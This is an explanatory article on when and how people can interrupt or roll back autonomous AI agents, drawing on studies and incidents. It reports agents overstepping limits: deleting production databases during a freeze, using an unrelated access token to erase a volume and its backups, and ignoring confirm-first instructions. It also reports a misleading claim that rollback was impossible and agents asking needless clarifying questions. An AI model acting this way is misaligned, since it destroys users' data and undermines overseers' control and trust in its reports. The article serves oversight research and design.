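# Choosing When to Interrupt an Autonomous AI Agent

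## What interrupting an AI agent means and when it can be done

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending messages. It can take dozens of actions in a row without a person's involvement. Interrupting an agent means halting or redirecting its work so that someone can examine it and decide what happens next. A person can do this before the work starts, at a scheduled pause, before a particular action or while the agent is working. A person can also step in after the agent has finished, but can then only accept the result or undo it.

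### How an agent works

A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a run proceeds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A person types an instruction. The software around the language model adds background to the instruction, including a list of the available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to execute a particular command or query. The software executes the call, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A step is one action and its result.

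Many agents also write a plan, a list of what they will do. The plan guides the model, which can revise it as results come in. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives an example from its coding agent. When told to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Nobody names the files in advance, because the output of each step determines the next one. A person who reviews only the plan therefore can't review the decisions the agent has yet to make.

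Runs differ greatly in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, while the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Bolin notes that a single stretch can contain hundreds of tool calls. Businesses that build their own agents have often let them do less before involving a person. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 68% of deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before they needed human intervention, and 47% took fewer than five.

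### An example: removing inactive customers

A company gives an agent access to its customer database and tells it to remove the inactive customers and notify them. The run takes 40 steps. All the figures are illustrative.

- Steps 1–8: the agent reads the structure of the database and a sample of records.
- Steps 9–14: it writes a query that selects the inactive customers.
- Steps 15–22: it tests the query on a copy of the database, checks the count and saves 3,000 email addresses.
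- Steps 23–28: it deletes 3,000 live records in six batches of 500.
- Steps 29–38: it sends 3,000 emails in ten batches of 300.
- Steps 39–40: it compares the counts and writes a report.

The instruction does not define "inactive". The agent's query selects everyone who has not logged in for 12 months, and 400 of those 3,000 people are paying customers who receive one invoice a year and have no reason to log in. The query, the test on the copy and the deletion all run without errors, and the test returns a plausible number. Only someone who knows about these customers is likely to recognise the mistake.

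In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe this kind of failure in general terms. A user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach it, and the agent's actions can stop serving that goal. Because agents work fast and across several systems, a small mistake can then spread.

### Five moments at which a person can step in

The earliest is plan review, in which a person reads the agent's plan and accepts or changes it before the work starts. The person usually starts it by choosing a setting that makes the agent propose a plan before acting. In Claude Code's plan mode, for instance, the agent explores the project and drafts a plan without editing the source files. Everything can still change at this point, but the reviewer sees only what the agent intends to do. In the example, that might be the single line "select customers with no login in 12 months". The reviewer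 can't yet see how many customers this selects or who they are.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to permit a single action. Some of that gap is probably because most single requests concern routine commands, while a plan offers more to disagree with.

A progress check is a scheduled pause at which a person confirms that the work so far is right. Whoever sets up the run schedules the pauses in advance, to come after a phase of the work, a number of steps or a length of time. The reviewer sees actual results, which after step 22 of the example would be the query, the count of 3,000 and a sample of the selected customers. The live database would still be intact at that point. The software has to save the state of the run at each pause. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), a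 guide to building business workflows with agents, warns that without a saved state the run cannot resume once the reviewer has answered.

Some schedules have the agent review its own work before a person is asked to. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent reviews its results after 10 tool calls or 5 minutes of execution, before it reports. It then continues, corrects the work, asks the user for clarification or qualifies its conclusion. This takes less of the person's attention, but it would protect the invoice customers only if the model noticed the ambiguity in "inactive".

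An approval gate is a rule that interrupts an agent when it proposes a certain kind of action and holds that action until a reviewer allows it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would place a gate before every file deletion, email and purchase, but generally not before reading files or searching the web. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that the software coordinating a group of agents can also trigger a review, for example when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual.

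At a gate, the person sees one command and perhaps a short explanation. In the example, the gate before step 23 shows a command to delete 500 records. Refusing it prevents all the damage, but the command alone gives little reason to refuse. The reviewer can also be a model. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. This reviewer is a separate model that judges the agent's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones.

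A mid-run stop halts an agent while it is working, outside any scheduled pause. A person triggers the stop, so they have to be watching or receive an alert. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress. A user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, but the correction waits until the current calls finish. The person sees recent commands and their results and can change only what the agent has not yet done. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next most common reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Experienced users interrupt more often than new ones.

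An agent can also pause its own run to ask the user a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the customer example, the agent could resolve the issue in a few seconds by asking about invoice customers at step 9. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

The last opportunity is review with rollback, in which a person examines the finished work and, where possible, restores an earlier state. The person may start this review, or a rule may hold the result for inspection before anyone relies on it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists such review as one of the three common patterns of oversight, along with approval before an action and a halt when a risk signal appears.

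The reviewer now has the complete record, the final state of the database, and possibly the first complaints. How much the reviewer can change depends on preparations made before the run. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a user can rewind the edits. According to Anthropic's guide, this protection does not cover databases and other remote systems, so the company in the example needs its own backup to restore the records. A backup cannot recall an email, so the company would have to take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one it cannot reverse, such as sending the 400 customers a correction notice.

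### The cost of stepping in early or late

Interrupting an agent early takes up a person's attention, possibly before there is anything to judge. Waiting provides more evidence but gives the agent time to do more damage. The table tracks the 400 invoice customers through the run, assuming they are spread evenly across the batches.

| When the person steps in | What the person can examine | Paying customers deleted | Paying customers wrongly emailed |
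|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review, before step 1 | A one-line description of "inactive" | 0 | 0 |
| Progress check, after step 22 | The query, the count and sample records | 0 | 0 |
| Approval gate, before step 23 | The first deletion command | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-run stop, after step 25 | Results of three deletion batches | 200 | 0 |
| Mid-run stop, after step 31 | Results of all deletions and three email batches | 400 | 120 |
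| Review after step 40 | The full record and any complaints | 400 | 400 |

The progress check works best here because it provides real evidence before the agent does any harm. This is possible only because the agent tests its query on a copy of the database. If it worked directly on the live database, it would already have deleted customer records by the time there were real results to check.

Early review can take a lot of time. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plans with the agent's ordinary plan mode, in 32 sessions with 16 participants. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with the tool and 8.2 minutes without it, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Either would be well worth the time to keep 400 paying customers, but not for a two-minute change to a draft document.

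Interrupting the agent at every step does not remove the trade-off. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each of the 40 steps, the approvals would take 20 minutes, and 24 of them would be for reading, drafting, testing or reporting. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that very frequent or hurried requests also lower the quality of the review.

Anthropic estimated from nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. That average is a poor guide to a particular run because the share can be much higher. In the customer example, the emails alone account for 10 of the 40 steps.

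### What makes oversight meaningful

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approval of every action. A person is in that position when they have the information to recognise a problem, the attention to notice it, the time to respond and the power to change the outcome, all at the same moment.

This working definition adapts one from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They hold that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They treat attention as part of self-control, and give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that the mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also includes retaining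 attention in self-control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues also compare their account with the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act.

Sterz and colleagues do not list time separately, though a person who cannot act before the harm occurs has no real power over it. For agents, time should be listed separately because there can be so little of it in which to act. The person must also have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, but choosing when to interrupt cannot give them those intentions.

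A 2026 incident shows how one missing condition, in this case enough time to react, can defeat an interruption. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records how a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent erased the company's live database and all its backups, and a 30-hour outage followed. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the agent had no permission to do this. A mid-run stop had almost no chance of working, because nine seconds is too short for a person to read a command, understand it and reach the stop key. An approval gate could have held the deletion.

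Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, did have time to respond. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes how an agent deleted hundreds of her emails while she repeatedly tried to stop it remotely. She had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was running. She saw the problem and was watching closely, but she couldn't stop the agent until she reached the machine. Sterz and colleagues call ineffective controls like this "pseudo-options" and give a malfunctioning stop button as an example.

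Any of the four conditions could fail in the customer database run. A gate that shows only the deletion command doesn't show that some of the customers are paying. If each deletion batch takes five seconds, the whole deletion takes half a minute, which leaves little time to stop it partway through. A person who has already approved 22 harmless steps may only glance at the twenty-third. If the agent hands each batch of 300 messages to a separate mail service, stopping the agent may not stop the batch that the service is already sending.

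## Sorting actions by how well they can be undone

How long a person can wait before stepping in depends on what it would take to undo the agent's actions. An action is restorable if someone can return the affected system exactly to its earlier state, as with an edit to a file that has a saved earlier version. An action is compensable if nobody can take it back but another action can offset at least some of the harm. For example, if the agent charges the wrong customer, the company can refund the money. An action is irreparable if neither is possible, such as sending a patient's medical record to a stranger, because nothing can make the stranger forget it.

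Research on automated planning uses a stricter test, which *POLAR* (2026) summarises. An action that takes a system from state s to state s′ is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads from s′ back to s. An email is irreversible by that test, and Anthropic also classed emails to customers as irreversible in its usage study. Separating compensable actions from irreparable ones is still useful, because a company can plan a refund or a correction in advance.

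The same action can belong to different classes in different settings. Railway, a company that hosts databases, used to give customers who deleted a storage volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds. The same request sent through its API (its interface for software) deleted the volume at once, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Whoever sorts an agent's actions therefore has to know which route the agent uses, where copies of the data are and how long they last.

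The table sorts the actions from the customer database example. The last row is an extra mistake that the agent did not make.

| Action | Class | Repair | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the query | Restorable | Return to the earlier version | Nothing |
| Deleting live records | Restorable if a separate backup exists | Copy the 400 records back | Gaps, if the backup is old |
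| Emailing 400 paying customers | Compensable | Send a correction notice | Customers who have already left |
| Attaching the customer list to an email | Irreparable | None | Recipients hold other people's details |

### Restoring an earlier state

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system's state at one moment. Restoring it is simple but discards every change made since. In the example, restoring a snapshot from just before step 23 would bring back the 2,600 customers the company did want to remove, and would erase any orders placed in the meantime. An engineer would do better to open the snapshot separately and copy out the 400 records.

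Version control software such as Git keeps successive versions of a project's files, so a person can reverse one change and keep the rest. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that Git does not track files outside the project or files that the user has told it to ignore. They also note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

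A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Until someone commits the changes, a rollback can undo them. The company could hold all six deletion batches in one open transaction while a person examines the result. However, an open transaction can keep other users waiting, and after the commit only a backup can restore the records.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined these methods in *GoEX*, an early undo system for agents. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that produces it, so people should review actions afterwards, with undo making that safe. For a database change, GoEX either held the transaction open until the user accepted it or asked the model to write a reverse operation, which it first tested on a small mock database. For calls to online services, it looked up a known reverse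 call. If it found none, it asked the model to write one, with no guarantee that it would work. Where no undo existed, GoEX used permissions to limit the possible damage, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

### Offsetting actions with sagas

Many tasks involve several companies' systems, and no single transaction can cover them all. A saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, splits such a task into steps that take effect immediately and pairs each with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

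Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a version for agents in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions for everything already done. It gets each action's compensating action from the developer's settings or the tool's description, or uses a model to find it.

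In one of their tests, an agent had to book flights for three people one at a time, and the researchers made the third booking fail. To recover cleanly, the agent had to cancel the other two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even with recovery instructions in its prompt. *SagaLLM* (2025), in which a model plans the steps and their compensating actions beforehand, succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they show that automatic compensation can fail.

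Compensation also has limits that better software can't remove. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail and may not reverse every consequence. RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it, so if nobody has paired the email tool with a correction notice, the rollback would skip the emails.

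Undo mechanisms of any kind are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Delaying what nobody can take back

Software can also hold an action back until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone and whether they can wait. A hotel booking goes through immediately, because the software can cancel it, perhaps for a fee. The software puts a confirmation email in a queue and notifies the agent, which carries on working. It sends the email if the task succeeds and discards it if the task fails.

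The researchers ran 500 trials in which a problem, such as a tool failure or a timeout, meant the email should not be sent. With the queue, no emails were sent. With compensation alone, 400 were. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email so that the software did not hold it, 300 were sent, so the safeguard depends on classifying actions correctly.

A queue like this would not have protected the 400 invoice customers by itself, because every step of that run succeeded and the software would have released the emails on schedule. The delay would have helped only if someone had used it to check who was on the list. Atomix allows an extra check just before release, but the user has to supply it.

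### Why rollback depends on discovery

Automatic recovery starts when software detects a failure. When an agent does the wrong thing without an error, recovery usually starts only when a person notices. The loss from a wrong action can be written as

L = U + hT

where U is the cost of the repair, h is the harm per hour while the error stands, and T is the number of hours until someone notices.

Suppose an engineer needs three hours, at $100 an hour, to copy the 400 deleted records back, so U is $300. While the records are missing, renewals fail and support staff can't find accounts, which costs $20 an hour, so h is $20. For the emails, writing a correction and answering replies costs $900, so U is $900. Every two hours, one customer worth $500 leaves because they think the company has closed their account, so h is $250. These figures are illustrative.

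| Action | U | h | Loss if noticed after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live deletion | $300 | $20 | $320 | $780 | $1,740 |
| Wrong emails | $900 | $250 | $1,150 | $6,900 | $18,900 |

The formula gives the value of an extra check. A $100 review pays for itself if it catches the deletion more than five hours sooner, or the emails more than 24 minutes sooner.

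The emails at least prompt complaints. If the agent had only deleted the records, nobody might have noticed until the next invoices were due. After 30 days, or 720 hours, the loss would be $14,700. If the company keeps backups for only 14 days, staff would have to rebuild the records by hand. At 15 minutes each, this would take 100 hours and cost $10,000, for a total loss of $24,400.

The formula is a simplification because U and h both change over time. Repair gets harder as people build on the error, and an email does harm more slowly once most recipients have read it.

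### How well people review finished work

Developers rely heavily on checking an agent's work after it finishes. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) discussed this kind of oversight more than any other. But developers often use spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything, according to interviews with 17 developers cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

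*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on how well people find errors in an agent's work. In the first, participants could watch and correct an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

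In the next study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the customer database, where the process was reasonable but the definition of "inactive" was wrong.

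The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people is a small sample, and all participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a reviewer will catch a mistake just because the evidence is available.

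Another problem is that the agent often writes the summary the reviewer reads. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that such a summary can hide the point where the decisive action occurred. For the customer database, a list of the deleted customers with their last payments would be more useful than a report that the counts match.

T is longer when reviewers can miss mistakes. Suppose a reviewer looks at the customer run after one hour and has a 50% chance of catching the mistake. If the reviewer misses it, complaints reveal it after 72 hours. The average delay is then 36.5 hours, and the average loss from the emails is $10,025, compared with $1,150 if the reviewer always caught the mistake.

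### What 290 reports of damaged files show

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm, 49 described demonstrated attacks and 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290 and then reviewed its labels.

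The software around the model contributed to 218 of the cases, the model to 168 and the user to 105, and many cases had several causes. Some models deleted files they had been told to archive. One tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" stands for the home folder on the command line. The surrounding software often blocked one deletion command but allowed others with the same effect. On the user's side, 80 reports involved automatic approval of actions, and 31 involved approval prompts that contained too little information.

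Zhong and colleagues assessed the damage in the 207 incidents and attacks. Where they could tell how recovery went, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

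These percentages cover only the incidents people report. Serious losses are more likely to be reported, so the share of agents' mistakes that are permanent is probably below 40%. People also can't report damage they haven't found, so the share they notice quickly is probably below 83%.

The researchers also built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent works as usual and sees its own edits. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier point. Only the user can accept the changes or discard the whole session.

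In a test of 11 tasks where a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documents, Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but the originals were still intact and a user could have rejected the changes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

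YoloFS can restore files that an agent has changed, deleted, moved or renamed. It can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. It also doesn't reverse changes to remote databases or recall emails, which are the actions that matter most in the customer example.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software development platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

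After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. The Stack noted that rollbacks already included database changes, according to Replit's documentation. Anyone who needs to know whether data is recoverable should check the documentation or ask the provider rather than rely on the agent's answer.

An approval gate before the deletion could have prevented the loss. Lemkin had in effect asked for one, but only through an instruction that the model could fail to follow. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That would keep an agent's mistakes during development from affecting real data, even if no one was watching.

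The PocketOS deletion on 24 April 2026 was harder to repair. An agent erased a live database in nine seconds. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. A single request to Railway, which hosted the database, removed the volume and the backups stored with it.

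Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping car rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April in a post reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

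Plan review would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent decided on the deletion only after starting work. An approval gate at Railway's end could have stopped the request, whichever software sent it. A delay would have made the deletion reversible, and Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions through its API. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume in the same way. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told them the deletion was permanent. A company should therefore not count on a provider's emergency backups unless the provider has promised access to them.

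In the formula, PocketOS had a very small T and a very large U because Crane noticed almost immediately but the repair took about three days. Noticing sooner would have made almost no difference, but a recent backup stored elsewhere would have prevented most of the loss.

### Where rollback falls short

Rollback can be the main safeguard if the action can be undone, the agent can't reach the backup, and someone will notice any error before other people act on it. Unreleased code changes often meet these conditions. People can review them after the run instead of during it, and can easily discard them.

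Leaked data fails the first condition because a company can cancel a stolen password but can't undo whatever someone did with it in the meantime, and personal information can't be cancelled at all. Secrets leaked in 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues assessed. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls compensation weaker than prevention for disclosures, and also for irreversible payments, messages and physical actions. A person therefore has to step in before any of these happen.

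Other people may also rely on a wrong result before anyone corrects it. If a manager sets next year's budget from a customer list that is missing 400 paying customers, restoring the list does not change the budget. Someone has to find out who used the wrong figures and tell them. Perera and colleagues point out that one agent's failed work may already have supplied data to other agents, whose actions may then be invalid too.

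A backup is only useful if it survives the mistake. PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted, and a Git history sits in a folder that an agent can erase. It is safer to keep a copy under a separate account that the agent can't access. Someone also has to test that the copy can be restored, preferably before an agent starts work on the live system.

Even a good backup becomes harder to use as work continues after an error. Restoring the old state removes valid changes along with the error, while keeping the new state means finding and correcting everything that depends on the error. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment system was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026)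 adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

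## Settling the goal and the plan before work starts

A rollback can restore the 400 deleted customer records, but it can't recall the emails those customers received. If someone had settled the meaning of "inactive" before the agent wrote its query, there would have been nothing to undo. Interrupting early works well when the agent follows the instruction competently but the instruction leaves something out.

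Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, divide what an instruction can leave out into four kinds of information:

- Goal: what the agent should produce. "Write the summary" leaves open who will read it and how long it should be.
- Input: which data, file or system to use. "The latest dataset" could be any of several files.
- Constraint: a rule or limit. "List top customers" could mean by revenue or by number of orders.
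- Context: background knowledge, such as who "the team" is.

The instruction "Remove the inactive customers" lacks a constraint, because it gives no rule for who counts as inactive. It also lacks context, because it omits the fact that some paying customers never log in.

Pu and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps by deleting details from tasks that agents could already do. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 100 original tasks involving online tools in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase could be worse than deleting it, because agents often guessed confidently instead of noticing the gap, as they might with "inactive."

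### How an answer loses value during a run

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple model of what a late answer is worth:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of receiving the missing information at time t, V(0) is the value of receiving it at the start, and C(t), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that information. The researchers expected goal information to lose value quickly, because the goal shapes almost everything the agent does, and input information to lose value more gradually, because it affects only the steps that use the data.

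In the customer example, the first eight steps only read the database, so C is zero and an answer is still worth its full value. Every later step depends on the definition of "inactive". After step 22, 14 of the 22 steps depend on it, so C is 0.64 and, under the model, an answer is worth at most 36% of its full value. But a correction at that point would still save all 400 customers, because the agent hasn't changed the live database.

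The model's assumption that committed actions can't be undone fails here, because the agent can easily rewrite a query. A more practical version would count only actions that are hard to undo. C would then stay at zero until the deletions begin at step 23.

### Testing when the answer arrives

Gulati and colleagues tested their predictions on 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection, in more than 6,000 runs. Instead of letting the agent ask questions, the software inserted a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the agent typically needed when it had the full instruction. The researchers also ran each task with the full instruction and with no message. They made three attempts under each condition and counted a success if at least one attempt worked.

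The table shows the share of cases solved, where a case is one task attempted by one model. The tool-use tasks come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, and the code-repair tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Tasks and missing information | Cases | No message | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
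| Tool use, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 30% most of the benefit had gone, and by 70% all of it had. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, without saying which. When the clarification came at 10%, the agents produced the right kind of file. At 50%, two of the three models had already built on the wrong format and had to discard three to five actions. At 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

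The researchers conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway through a run, but the evidence for this is weak. At both 30% and 50% of the run, input information raised success in the tool-use tasks from 0.33 to 0.36, a difference of about one case. At 30%, goal information had kept 26% of the benefit it had at 10%, and input information had kept 23%, so they lost value at much the same rate.

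Late clarification sometimes helped in Gulati and colleagues' experiments, so their results don't support the stronger claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In the code-repair tasks, a constraint supplied at 90% still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, and late goal and input information helped too. In the tool-use tasks, input information at 90% did worse than no message, but only by about two cases. The code-repair figures may overstate the benefit of late answers, however. A fully informed agent needed only one action for some of those tasks, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

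The numbers are small throughout. The goal curve for tool use represents 14, 9, 8, 7 and 7 successes out of 18, so the steep early drop reflects a difference of only five successes. Those tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, which put the 10% point after the first or second action. A third set of tasks, simulated office work, showed little effect of timing because the agents solved at most 29% of them even with the full instruction. Delay still wasted work there, as the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero at 10% to 22% at 90%.

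The models are also from an older generation: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for tool use only, DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models may detect more gaps without help or recover better from a late answer, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents. It still makes sense to state the goal before the first action. But someone who notices a missing limit late in a run should still mention it, because the code-repair results suggest that late information can help.

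### Agents that ask too little or too much

The agent may have to notice gaps in an instruction that the person who wrote it missed. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions, in which agents could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

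The prompt told the agents that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it, although the researchers call these sessions unscripted. Without that hint, the agents would probably have asked less often. It is also doubtful that GPT-5.2 is an over-asker, as the researchers label it, because every task was missing some information.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 tasks, so that an agent had to ask about all of them to succeed. On database queries, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 91% of tasks with full information but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped itself in everyday use, 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between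 approaches and only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

Agents can also ask for information they already have. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam. The agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. Four of the five small open models they studied asked unnecessary questions like this for 82–93% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so for about 36%. The researchers had screened 13 model families for ones that over-ask but sometimes act directly, so these rates aren't typical of agents in general.

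Better detection of ambiguity might not solve the problem. Zavattari and colleagues found from the models' internal activity that four of the five had correctly registered the request as clear but asked for clarification anyway. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the simulated supervisor's workload.

Instructions worked better on a larger model. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs instead of 186. But it also completed less of the work, with the gain in task completion from asking questions falling from 23 to 17 percentage points.

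*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers a more selective rule, under which the agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools. A person preparing a run can apply much the same rule by answering the questions only people can answer and letting the agent look up the rest.

### What plan review can and can't catch

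A plan can reveal an omission that neither the person nor the agent has raised. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, especially as most people in a separate Anthropic test approved a dangerous command. But the difference could be just as large if users paid equal attention to both.

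A plan contains more decisions that a user could object to than a single request does, and that alone could explain the gap. Suppose a user objects to 3% of decisions, whether they appear in a plan or a request. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Plans may also be wrong more often, because they involve guesses about what the user wants. In addition, people may save plan mode for difficult tasks, and may reject a plan only to request a revision.

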